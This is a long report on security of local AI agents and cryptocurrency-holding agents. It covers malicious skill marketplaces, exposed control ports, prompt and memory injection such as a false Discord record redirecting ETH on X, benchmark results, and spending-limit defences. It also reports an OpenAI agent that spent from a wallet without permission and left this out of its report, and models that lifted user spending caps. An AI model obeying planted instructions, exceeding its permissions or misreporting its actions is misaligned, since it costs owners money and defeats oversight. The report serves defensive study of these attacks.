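| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | Judged "likely malicious" |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% | Two researchers reviewed all 620 flagged skills |
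| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Observed behaviour, then review by two researchers |

Part of the gap comes from where the studies got their skills, since ClawHavoc targeted ClawHub. The standard of proof also matters a good deal. Liu and colleagues first narrowed their set to 4,287 skills with suspicious patterns. They then ran each one in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys as bait. In these tests, 762 skills did something suspicious, and two researchers working separately confirmed 157 as malicious.

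That method misses any skill that waits longer than a minute to act. The researchers re-examined a sample of 413 unconfirmed skills and found that 93 per cent contained triggers that had not fired in time. If most of those triggers were malicious, the true share of malicious skills would be nearer 4 per cent than 0.16 per cent. The researchers did not establish whether they were, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

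Automated scans can also overcount malicious skills. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, found malicious characteristics in hundreds of the first 3,016 OpenClaw skills it analysed, but notes that many flagged skills merely had poor security practices. Snyk found a critical security issue in 13.4 per cent of skills, seven times the share that it confirmed as malicious. Gen's figure of 15 per cent may also include skills that are insecure but not malicious. For ClawHub in early February, estimates of the malicious share between 2 and 12 per cent seem defensible.

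These figures don't measure a user's chance of infection, because some skills have thousands of users and others have none. Lakera's *The agent skill ecosystem* traced 44 skills to ClawHavoc and counted more than 12,559 downloads, but the attackers were inflating download counts, so the total is weak evidence of actual use.

Marketplaces have improved since then but haven't solved the problem. The two registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. ClawHub added its own moderation and VirusTotal's checks, but *MalSkills* still found malicious skills there. Code scanners struggle with skills because 84 per cent of the flaws that Liu and colleagues catalogued were in plain-language instruction files. *ClawHub Security Signals* found that the scanners also disagree with one another. They can't easily determine whether a skill needs the access it requests. For example, permission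 to read all of the owner's email is reasonable for a mail assistant but alarming for a calculator.

### Control ports open to the internet

OpenClaw's Gateway is meant to accept connections only from its own machine, but many owners expose it to the whole internet. *ASTELD* gives three causes: owners misconfigure Docker (a tool that runs programs in isolated containers), install OpenClaw on a rented cloud server, or expose the Gateway deliberately, for instance to reach the agent while travelling.

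An attacker can reach an agent directly through a Gateway port exposed to the internet, without using a web page or skill. Automated scans find the port, and if the Gateway has no password or a known flaw, the attacker can read its files or send it commands. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* reports that scans in January 2026 found more than 900 gateways without authentication, which leaked keys and conversation histories.

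Counts of exposed installations then rose very quickly. McCauley and colleagues found over 17,000 internet-facing gateways at the start of February. By late March there were about 500,000, according to *ASTELD*, and attackers could directly take over more than 15,000 of them, or about 3 per cent, by known methods. OpenClaw's gateways require authentication by default, so an exposed gateway is not necessarily open to attackers.

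OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, stops a network installation that would expose the agent without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

### Changes to the agent's own settings

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* shows how an attacker who has got in once can use the agent's own settings to keep access. Text planted in something the agent read made it add a chat channel that the attacker controlled, without the user clicking on anything. The attacker could then send orders through this channel as the owner would. The researchers also altered the file that describes the agent's identity and scheduled a task to reinforce the change, which maintained the attacker's access.

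An attacker who has taken over an OpenClaw server can also change its configuration to switch off user confirmation and run commands outside the sandbox, according to MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems.

These attacks work because the agent can write to the files that govern its behaviour. McCauley and colleagues recommend that developers put these files where the agent can't change them and ask the user to approve any new skill, tool or standing instruction. The drawback is that OpenClaw would have to interrupt its owner more often. It could still extend itself, for example by writing a new skill when a task calls for one, and this ability is part of why people like it.

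### What OpenClaw has fixed

According to OpenClaw, the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 of them, almost five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. Many of the invalid reports described the agent running commands, which it is designed to do. The maintainers have fixed many flaws, including faulty authentication and ways around the sandbox. They also changed how the project handles passwords and keys to keep them out of prompts and logs.

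*OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (ClawBeat, 2026) summarises an audit of OpenClaw that the security company Trail of Bits completed in September. The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and OpenClaw fixed all those that needed action. Some involved permissions that were lost as a request passed through several steps. The audit was part of a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, which also funds OpenClaw, so it was not fully independent. Still, 24 is a modest number compared with the hundreds of flaws that OpenClaw had published in the spring.

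OpenClaw 2.0 hides credentials from the model and can restrict the agent to one folder, but TechSpot reports that sandboxing is still off by default. The new store for secrets does not encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The researchers had given the agents administrator rights and turned off the guardrails. OpenClaw's maintainers object that the paper presented this as the default setup, and they think critics ignore OpenClaw's purpose as an assistant for one trusted person. Their objection is fair about the guardrails but weaker about the lack of a sandbox, because OpenClaw runs without one by default.

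### What a sandbox stops

If the print shop's owner turns on the sandbox, the Gateway still runs on the shop's computer, but it passes the model's commands to a container with its own file system. The owner decides beforehand which folders the container includes and whether programs inside it can use the network. A command can access only the files in the container, and its output goes back to the model. If something goes wrong, the owner can delete the container and start a new one.

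A container would have greatly limited HiddenLayer's attack. The malicious script would have run inside the container, where it could not have read the stored keys unless the owner had put them there. With the network off, the script could not have downloaded anything.

The file of standing tasks is harder to protect because it sits in the agent's workspace, which the agent normally needs to write to. If the owner gives the sandbox write access to this folder, a command inside the sandbox can still plant lasting instructions. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep the files that govern the agent elsewhere or give the agent read-only access to them.

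A sandbox also doesn't prevent the misuse of tools it permits. The shop's agent has to read invoices and send email, so a planted instruction can make it email the invoices to a stranger without breaking the sandbox's rules. Paying a forged invoice wouldn't break them either. An attacker who has the Gateway's access token can simply turn the sandbox off, because the setting that controls it is outside the sandbox. Some developers add software that monitors the agent for suspicious behaviour, but Buterin warns that an attack can be over before the software detects it. He therefore wants sandboxes as well, or at least delays and confirmation for critical actions.

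Restricting an agent makes it less useful, which probably explains why OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default. With the sandbox on, a first-time owner would find that the agent can't open many of the files on the computer.

### One large target or many small ones

Some of these attacks work on hosted agents too. Trail of Bits used prompt injection to audit Comet, a commercial AI browser, and found weaknesses. A hosted agent with access to the shop's mailbox can also leak its contents.

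The danger from a skill depends a lot on where its code runs. Claude Code and Gemini CLI use models on company servers but run skills on the user's machine, so their users face much the same danger as OpenClaw's. 1Password's *From magic to malware* notes that many agents are adopting the same open format for skills. Liu and colleagues contrast skills with the customised chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. An earlier study found that 2,051 of 755,297 chatbots there broke OpenAI's policies, but they ran on OpenAI's servers and had no access to the user's disk. Open control ports and the flaw in NemoClaw, by contrast, come from running software at home.

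Patches also reach local agents more slowly. Judging by their versions, roughly a third of the exposed OpenClaw servers that McCauley and colleagues examined still lacked the fix for the one-click attack, though it had been out for only days. No provider watches local agents for spreading attacks, so outside researchers did much of this work for OpenClaw by auditing ClawHub and scanning the internet. They could get a malicious skill removed from the marketplace, but that did not remove it from computers that already had it.

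The main argument for local agents is that a thief who breaks into one machine gets only one person's data. Suppose there are a million users, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being breached each year. If one provider hosts all the agents, everyone loses their data about once every thousand years on average. If each user runs a separate machine and the breaches are independent, about 1,000 people lose their data every year. The average number of victims is the same, but a single breach can expose everyone only when one provider hosts all the agents.

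Both assumptions are weak. A large provider employs security staff, so its chance of a breach should be lower than a print shop's, though it also attracts far more capable attackers. Breaches of local agents are also not independent, because the machines run the same software and install skills from the same marketplace. Every copy of OpenClaw had the one-click flaw before the fix. An attacker still had to get each owner to click on a link, which limits the damage, but much less than having to find a separate way into each of a million machines would.

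A central service that local agents depend on can also leak their data. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its misconfigured database had exposed the keys and private messages of more than 32,000 agents, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*. The agents' owners could not have prevented this by securing their own machines.

A hosted agent is probably safer against the attacks described here for someone like the print shop's owner, who has no security training and keeps the default settings. An expert who uses a sandbox, installs updates promptly and writes the few skills the agent needs could well be safer running it on their own machine.

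### Agents at work that nobody knows about

The danger extends to companies when an employee installs a local agent on a work computer. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, classes such agents with privileged accounts, which companies normally list, limit and review. An agent that an employee installs independently is missing from that list. It uses the employee's own accounts and may take its orders through an ordinary messaging app, so the company's records show the employee opening files and sending email. The records look much the same if a stranger's text has taken over the agent. Krebs on Security (2026) says such tools blur the line between a trusted co-worker and an insider threat.

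Nobody has a good count of these agents. Gen said in February that it had seen thousands of its customers running OpenClaw, but its customers are mostly consumers.

Employers could ban local agents, but a ban is hard to enforce when the security team can't see the agents. Goldman (2026) writes in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that there is little chance of squashing employees' curiosity. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* advises companies to run OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. This is sound advice for an experiment, but it rules out most of the work employees would want an agent to do.

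OpenClaw recommends that companies turn on sandboxing and give separate agents and credentials to groups that should not share access. Its newer versions produce activity records that a security team can monitor. These measures help only with agents that the company knows about. Replacing OpenClaw with a commercial product may change less than an employer expects, because developers of proprietary agents often copy or adapt the designs of open projects, as *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) observes. A commercial product does give the security team a supplier to contact if an agent leaks company data.

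## How agents that hold cryptocurrency are tricked into sending it

An attacker who takes over an agent with a wallet can make it send them money directly, whereas an attacker who takes over an ordinary agent gets files or passwords that they must still turn into money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and make purchases, treats prompt injection as more severe in finance for this reason, and because nobody can reverse the resulting transaction.

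The expected loss from an attack is the chance that it works, multiplied by the amount sent and by the share the victim never gets back. A cryptocurrency wallet pushes the unrecoverable share close to 100 per cent, because no bank can recall the payment and the recipient is an address with no name attached, though it doesn't make the model easier to deceive. If banks recovered half the money from similar attacks on bank accounts (a made-up figure), the same mistake would cost about twice as much with a wallet. Attackers would also keep about twice as much, which gives them a reason to try more often.

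Small wallets may not be safe either. In August 2026, Ryan Kirkley, who runs the Global Settlement Network, argued that hackers used to ignore a person worth $20,000 because the theft took too much work for the money, but that an agent could now go after everyone, according to The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026). Kirkley was speculating, but his economic reasoning seems right.

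### Three ways to corrupt what the model reads

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, mostly the work of researchers at Princeton, examines these attacks in detail. It describes everything the model receives at a given moment as a context with four parts, *c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*):

- *p* is the user's prompt, such as "pay this week's invoices".
- *d* is data from outside, such as the invoices themselves or a web page.
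- *k* is fixed knowledge that stays the same from one task to the next.
- *h* is the history of earlier interactions, including past payments.

Given this context, the model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions, and the agent carries out the most probable one. The attacker cannot change the model, so they add something to the context. The attack succeeds if the most probable sequence then includes an action the user did not want, such as a transfer to the attacker.

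The paper covers attacks on three of the four parts. An attacker who can talk to the agent can put malicious instructions in the prompt, *p*. This can happen to agents that answer strangers on social media. An attacker can also plant instructions in the outside data, *d*, as with the white type at the foot of an invoice. Memory injection corrupts the history, *h*. If the attacker can write to the database where the agent keeps its history, they can insert a false record directly. Otherwise, they can send the agent a message that it will store and later read back as part of its own history, which requires no special access.

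### A false record on Discord, a payment on X

The researchers tried these attacks on ElizaOS. They gave an agent an account on X and a wallet on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose coins are practically worthless. Then they replied to one of its posts and asked it to transfer 0.001 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to "my other account", and it did. When they repeated the request on the main Ethereum network, the agent sent real ETH worth a few dollars at most.

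A simple defence stopped this crude attack. The researchers put tags around text from X and told the model to treat anything inside them as data, not instructions. But the defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, apparently because the successful transfer in the agent's history made a stranger's request look like another genuine one.

The cause was the way ElizaOS stored its history. It kept conversations from all users and all platforms in one database, and it supplied this shared history to the model as context. The researchers exploited this in an attack that began on Discord, a chat service, and ended on X:

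1. On Discord, the attacker sent the agent a long message. Most of it imitated ElizaOS's own records and gave the attacker's address as the destination for transfers. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers.
2. The agent answered the question about flowers and ignored the rest, but it stored the entire message.
3. On X, another user asked the agent to send ETH to an address of their choice.
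4. The agent retrieved its history, including the false record, and sent the ETH to the attacker's address.

This transfer used test money. A filter on X would not have flagged the user's request, because the request was legitimate. A stranger had sent the malicious text earlier, on another platform.

The researchers also attacked the database directly, using an agent for Cosmos, another group of blockchains. They inserted an instruction to send all future transfers to a different recipient, and the agent redirected the next test payment. A real attacker would first have to break into the database, which is harder, though many ElizaOS agents keep theirs with online storage services.

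The print shop's agent serves only its owner, unlike the ElizaOS agent, which many people used. But strangers' emails and the owner's instructions can end up in the same memory. An email could therefore put a false note about a supplier's bank details into that memory, and the agent could later use it to make a payment, just as the false record entered on Discord affected what the ElizaOS agent did on X. The note could misdirect every payment to that supplier until the owner finds and deletes it.

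Hosted agents are somewhat better protected. In a follow-up study, *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) note that ChatGPT and Claude keep conversation histories on company servers, where outsiders can't easily tamper with them. Other agents often leave their history on the user's device or with a third party. This protection depends on how well the company secures its servers. The same study cites a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that was open to the public and exposed users' chats and access keys. A secure server also doesn't help if the agent itself stores the false record after reading a malicious email.

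Allen and colleagues note that running an agent inside protected hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), could prevent a compromised computer from altering the agent's memory, although the operator might still be able to erase recent memories by returning the agent to an earlier state. A TEE would also preserve a false record that arrived in an ordinary message.

### Why hiding the key did not prevent the transfers

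ElizaOS hid its private keys from the model, but none of these attacks needed them, because the wallet plugin signed the transfers that the model requested. Once the attacker had deceived the model, no other part of the system could have detected the deception.

Hiding the key is still worthwhile because a thief who had it could empty the wallet. Someone who deceives the model can make only the transfers that the plugin allows, and only until the owner removes the false record.

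The researchers considered a more limited plugin that could receive money and check balances but not send anything, which would be safe but useless for paying invoices. A list of approved recipients or a confirmation on the owner's phone would leave the agent more useful, though somewhat less convenient. The agent must not be able to remove such limits itself. In tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models lifted spending caps that users had set when the models could read the one-time passwords in the user's email, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

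### CrAIBench

The Princeton researchers built CrAIBench to measure how often such attacks work. It simulates 33 blockchain actions in three environments. One covers basic operations such as transfers, another covers trading, and the third covers tasks involving DAO votes or NFTs (unique digital items). The main test has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attack cases. A smaller set has 31 single-step tasks and 121 attack cases.

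In the prompt injection tests, the malicious text appeared in the results of the agent's tools, such as a file it had opened. The researchers wrapped it in the most effective format from earlier research, which addressed both the user and the model by name. In the memory injection tests, the same core text appeared after a neutral introduction, as a summary of the agent's past plans. If anything, this setup gave prompt injection an advantage.

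The researchers tested four models with three sets of standing instructions. One set was ordinary, one warned the model about risky instructions in its memory and tools, and one told it to get the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. All three sets marked retrieved text as data. The table combines the paper's results for the three environments to show the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal.

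| Model | Attack | Ordinary instructions | Security warning | Confirmation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt injection | 59% | 58% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Memory injection | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection | 74% | 29% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | Memory injection | 95% | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Prompt injection | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Memory injection | 78% | 64% | 46% |
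| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Prompt injection | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Memory injection | 75% | 51% | 40% |

Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models, but memory injection worked three times out of four under ordinary instructions. The paper's headline figure for this model, 55.1 per cent, averages the results from all three sets of instructions.

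Requiring confirmation gave the best results of any defence in the table, partly because it stopped the agents from acting at all, rather than improving their judgement. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 tasks under ordinary instructions but only 25 when it had to ask for confirmation, presumably because the simulation had no user to give it. Claude Sonnet 3.7's total fell less, from 126 to 101.

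### Why warnings failed against false memories

One of the paper's examples shows how a false memory can defeat a warning. The user asked GPT-4o to look up their last spot trade, double the amount and buy that much ETH. The agent's memory contained a false record requiring it to begin every trading task by selling 5 ETH and sending the proceeds to a "safe account", supposedly to protect the user's funds. The agent did this, then bought 6 ETH as the user had asked, and reported the sale as a security measure.

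GPT-4o had instructions to avoid risky actions and to be wary of what it found in memory. But the false record was written as a precaution, so the instruction to avoid risk was also a reason to follow it. The researchers think this happens because models treat their own history as trustworthy. A note about how the agent handled a similar task last time looks like useful experience, so it raises less suspicion than a stranger's demand for money on a web page. It is hard to solve this by warning the model to ignore its memory, because the agent needs that memory to use past experience.

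Some false records also contradicted the instruction to require confirmation. In the DAO and NFT tasks, a sample record described a vote as pre-approved and needing no confirmation. Attacks in that environment succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7 60 per cent of the time when its instructions required confirmation, and 31 per cent of the time when they contained the general security warning.

CrAIBench places the false record directly in front of the model, whereas a real attacker has to get the agent to store the record and then hope that the agent retrieves it at the right moment. The rates in the table show how often the attack works once both have happened.

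### Retraining the model

Retraining worked much better than warnings. The researchers fine-tuned, or further trained, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, on 2,199 blockchain requests, with versions that contained false memories, and 3,000 ordinary requests. GPT-4o supplied short examples of sound reasoning for each request.

Retraining the model cut the success rate on the 121 single-step attack cases from 85.1 per cent (103 attacks) to 1.7 per cent (2 attacks). The retrained model completed the user's actual task in 85.1 per cent of these cases, up from 44.6 per cent. It also did slightly better than the original when there was no attack. Warnings in the prompt stopped only about 30 per cent of the attacks on the original model and made it less useful.

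The retraining does not seem to have reduced usefulness, at least on these tasks, but the test was narrow. It covered only single-step tasks, the easy part of CrAIBench, while an agent that reads an invoice, checks a price and then pays takes several steps. The attacks also resembled the training examples, and the paper reports no test against attackers who know about the retraining and adapt to it.

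The owner of an open-weight model can retrain it without asking anyone, whereas a hosted model's customer mostly depends on the provider. This is an advantage of local models. But the print shop's owner is unlikely to put together 5,000 training examples, so in practice someone else would have to publish a retrained model.

### What changed with newer models

CrAIBench tested models that are now well out of date. None of the newer studies repeats its tests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but together the newer studies suggest that current models resist crude attacks well and carefully designed ones much less well.

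In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest with cash prizes, in which people tried to persuade a simulated bank's agent to make forbidden payments. He then replayed them on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. When the rules allowed payments only to approved recipients, the models made a forbidden transfer in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2 per cent. Uchibeke's company makes software that blocks such transfers, so it had no commercial reason to understate the failure rate.

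That average is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do, however. Two of the 790 contest sessions produced half of the forbidden transfers. When Uchibeke replayed whole conversations, 111 of the 113 forbidden transfers at one level of the rules came from a group of 103 attempts that used forged receipts. A forged receipt is a false record of the past, like the false history in ElizaOS, but here the attackers presented it to the agent directly.

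Attacks succeed more often in other tests. *INFUSE* (2026) found that prompt injection succeeded in 19.6 per cent of runs on average, and that newer models were not consistently safer. It succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 (12.6 per cent) than against the older GPT-5 (26.3 per cent), but less often still against the small GPT-5-Nano (8.4 per cent).

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) comes closest to the print shop's situation. It put Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku in charge of a wallet on a test blockchain, for ten tasks each. Both ignored a forged invoice with an attacker's address, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge, a service that claims to move coins between blockchains, after reading about it in the documentation. Haiku also reported trying to follow two other malicious instructions, which a safety filter blocked. The sample is tiny, and the models knew they were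 on a test network, which may have made them more careful. Still, the fake bridge probably worked for the same reason as a false memory, since an agent expects to follow documentation.

Memory injection has changed more than prompt injection. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the full attack sequence that CrAIBench left out. A single email had to make the agent store a false memory without telling the user, and that memory had to affect the agent's later actions. Standard hand-written attacks failed every time on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then trained a model to write the emails. When the agent was handling email in the background, these attacks succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 71.4 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked the agent to check the email, the rates were 75 and 48 per cent. Financial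 loss was one of several kinds of harm in the test, and the agents had no cryptocurrency wallets.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026). It stored only 15 of 200 false memories meant to influence an agent's actions, while GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8 per cent of the false memories. The two results for Sonnet are probably compatible, because Pulipaka and colleagues used one template for all their attacks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model wrote a new email for each false memory. A model that recognises a template may still accept a message written for a single attack.

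Attacks also get harder when the agent has many genuine memories. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the best success rate against GPT-4o-mini was 38 per cent when the memory already contained correct records. It fell to 6 per cent when the agent retrieved three records at a time instead of ten. A shop with years of correct payments on file might therefore be harder to fool. I would not rely on this for a supplier's bank details, because a note saying the details changed last week is supposed to override the older records.

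*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) found that, across 2,520 attacks, none of the defences it tested prevented agents from storing the false record. However, isolating the agent's memory reduced the share of runs with harmful actions from nearly 100 per cent to 11 per cent. This suggests that developers may do better to limit the actions a memory can trigger than to try to keep out every false one.

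### Deceived models, stolen access and agents' own decisions

An agent's wallet can send money that the owner never meant to spend because someone deceived the model, because someone broke into the operator's account and gave orders as the operator, or because the agent made the transfer without any attacker involved. The blockchain records a valid signature and a transfer in all three cases, so investigators need the agent's logs to tell them apart. Deception and account theft need different defences, because making a model better at detecting forged invoices would not protect an operator whose password has been stolen.

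The documented cases below involve little or no real money, and none is a theft from a customer. They show how each kind of failure happens, but not how often.

The clearest case of a deceived model is the ElizaOS agent that sent real ETH to a stranger on X, although the stranger was a researcher and the wallet belonged to the research team. Criminals are trying the same thing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The hidden text is evidence that thefts were attempted, but not that any succeeded.

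As an example of stolen access, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* cites a demonstration on the Virtuals platform in which hackers changed the files that define an agent's character so that it would promote fraudulent tokens. The hackers replaced the operator's instructions rather than tricking the model into mistaking a stranger's text for them, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have been vulnerable.

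An agent can also misspend cryptocurrency without an attacker, as an OpenAI agent did on 26 June 2026. An internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed test coins to pay network fees. When it couldn't get free ones, it spent coins from a wallet it had no permission to use, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). It also left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The coins were on Sepolia and had little real value. But the model was under the control of one of the largest AI companies, so hosting by a company doesn't on its own prevent an agent from spending money without permission.

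Agents can also lose money to dishonest sellers. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 current models small budgets in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Nine of the models fell for a trap at least once. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. The payments were real but tiny, often a tenth of a cent. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway that connected the agents to their models.

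The models differed greatly. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks that involved a dishonest seller, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received for a second payment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. An owner who chooses a cheaper model from the same company may get much worse protection without realising it. The agents had their own purchase records, so a few lines of ordinary code could have compared each request with earlier receipts before paying.

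## Spending limits and human confirmation

A few lines of code can compare a payment request with old receipts by checking a number or an address, then allow or block the payment. The story in a forged invoice can't affect the result because the code doesn't process it. The strongest safety argument for giving agents blockchain accounts builds on such checks. If a smart contract or a separate signing device enforces a limit, the limit holds even when an attacker has completely deceived the model, because nothing the model writes can change it.

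Suppose the print shop's owner sets a $100 daily spending limit in the smart contract, and a stranger's email gets the agent to try to send $4,000 to a new account. The contract rejects the payment because it exceeds the limit, however the attacker words the email. A limit written only in the agent's instructions is much weaker, because the model reads it as text, just as it reads the email, and the email could override it.

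All this assumes that the agent can't raise the limit itself, but most of the models in the Cornell Tech and Yale tests did raise it. The controls for changing the limit therefore have to be somewhere the agent can't reach. On a home computer without a sandbox, they can't be in any file the owner can open, because the agent can open it too.

### How a programmable account limits an agent

An ordinary blockchain account has one key, and whoever holds that key can send all the money in the account. A programmable account is a smart contract that holds the money and checks each transfer against its rules before allowing it. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent one with fewer permissions.

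Base's *Spend Permissions* documents a contract of this kind. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers it to customers and lists control of an agent's spending among its uses. It works like this:

1. The owner signs a permission that names the account, the spender (here the agent's address), the token, the allowance per period, the length of the period, and the start and end dates.
2. When the agent needs money, it calls the contract and asks for an amount.
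3. The contract adds that amount to what the agent has already taken in the current period. If the total exceeds the allowance, or the permission has expired, the transaction fails.
4. Otherwise the contract moves the tokens from the owner's account to the agent's address.
5. When the period ends, the count starts again from zero. The owner can revoke the permission at any time.

This permission limits how much the agent gets, but not whom it pays. Once the coins reach the agent's address, the agent can send them anywhere. An owner who also wants to restrict the recipients needs another control, such as a session key. Eco's *ERC-7715 Session Keys 2026* describes a draft Ethereum standard for these short-lived keys, which can sign transactions only up to a spending cap, with approved contracts, and until they expire. The expiry also limits how long a thief can use a stolen key.

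A list of approved recipients would stop payment of the forged invoice, whatever the amount, provided nobody adds the attacker to the list. However, the owner would have to approve every new supplier, and approve again any existing supplier that really does change accounts.

Small details of the rules can matter a lot. If a $100 daily limit resets at a fixed time, a thief can take $100 just before the reset and another $100 just after. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, closes this gap by using rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. It also requires a human to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions, in some cases with a biometric check. But it allows a payment if any one of the owner's policies allows it, so a forgotten loose policy can override several strict ones.

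### Limits before and after the act

Allen and colleagues divide guardrails for agents into those that work before an agent acts, such as spending caps and limits on the number of transactions, and those that work afterwards, such as circuit breakers. A circuit breaker suspends an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices swing wildly. Reputation cannot replace either kind of guardrail, because an agent acquires a bad reputation only after the money has been lost.

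A cap controls how fast money can leave, but not for how long. If the wallet holds *B* dollars, the daily cap is *c*, and the owner takes *t* days to notice the theft, the thief gets at most

loss = min(*B*, *c* × *t*).

If a wallet holds $10,000 and has a spending cap of $100 a day, a thief can take $300 in three days, and all of it in 100 days if the owner never notices. An easy way to limit the loss is to keep less money in the wallet. If the owner keeps $500 there and tops it up by hand, the thief can take at most $500 before the agent's payments start to fail, which even an inattentive owner will probably notice.

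A circuit breaker is meant to shorten *t*, but a patient thief can avoid tripping it. If the agent normally spends $80 a day and the breaker trips at twice that, a thief who takes the full $100 every day will never trip it. A tighter setting would suspend the agent on busy days. Allen and colleagues treat it as an open research question which safety rules a blockchain can enforce on an agent that controls assets there.

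A single daily cap also works badly for a business. The print shop's paper supplier might charge $1,800 a month. A $100 cap would block that payment, but an $1,800 cap would let a thief take $5,400 in three days. The owner could set a separate cap for each supplier, which AESP allows, or keep the low cap and approve large payments personally.

### Testing the limits against attacks

*Proof-Gated Signing* compared several kinds of guard on a simulated blockchain, using 140 scripted attacks and 120 honest transactions.

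| Guard | Attacks prevented | Honest transactions completed |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved contracts, functions and recipients | 71% | 83% |
| Simulating the transaction and checking the result against a spending policy | 58% | 97.5% |
| The same checks, plus conditions that the wallet enforces while the transaction runs | 94% | 97.5% |

Simulation did worst because it shows what a transaction would do at the time of the check, and an attacker can change the conditions before the transaction runs. In one attack, the agent paid a supplier in a token whose creator could set a transfer fee. The fee was zero during the simulation, but the attacker then raised it to between 30 and 90 per cent, and the supplier received only the remainder.

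The strongest guard attaches conditions to the payment, for example that the supplier must receive at least $500. If a condition fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. None of the 50 attacks that relied on a last-minute change earned the attacker anything against this guard. The conditions added about $0.10 to $3 to the cost of a typical Ethereum transaction, depending on how busy the network was.

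All nine attacks that got past the policy were slow drains. The attacker ran a crooked exchange that took about 1.8 per cent of each trade, which the policy accepted as a normal trading cost, and had the agent trade there repeatedly. A budget of $5,000 per session stopped each drain after the attacker had made between $4,530 and $4,760. The budget limited the damage, as the formula predicts. But it also counted ordinary fees as losses, and in a separate run it blocked nine of 200 honest transactions.

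One researcher designed both the attacks and the winning guard, so the percentages poorly predict how the guard would do against real thieves. The guard also works only if it holds the signing key, because an agent with the key could send transactions without the guard checking them.

### A button the agent can't press

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the private key and has its own screen and buttons. The key never leaves the device, so software on the computer can't copy it.

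Ledger, a French company that makes these devices, released a toolkit for agents on 16 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026). An agent that uses the toolkit can check balances and draft transactions by itself. To move money, it sends the draft to the device, which displays the details and signs only after a person confirms them there. Ledger also documents a queue where an agent running elsewhere can leave proposals for the owner to review later. Ledger describes these tools as in early development.

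In Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), company executive Ian Rogers argues that people should stop trying to build the rules into the model. He thinks models are useful because they are unpredictable, so the final check must be predictable. He compares the problem to early online shopping, when a card number identified an account but not the person using it, until the card industry added a check at the moment of purchase. Rogers wants routine payments to go through automatically under rules the owner has set on secure hardware, and the owner to press a button to approve the rest. Ledger's July release included the button approval, and the company promised to add the rules for agents' routine payments later in the year.

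Rogers also dismisses approval on a phone or laptop, where malware could alter what the owner sees. He works for a company that sells the alternative, but he is right about local agents, because an attacker who has taken over an agent on the shop's computer may also control the window where the owner gives permission.

Ledger points out that a compromised agent can request a signature but can't produce one, so the attacker has to deceive the owner. The device will correctly display the amount and address from a forged invoice, but the address is a string of 40 characters, and the owner can't tell from it that it belongs to a thief. Some thieves generate addresses that resemble a familiar one, hoping that the owner checks only the first and last few characters.

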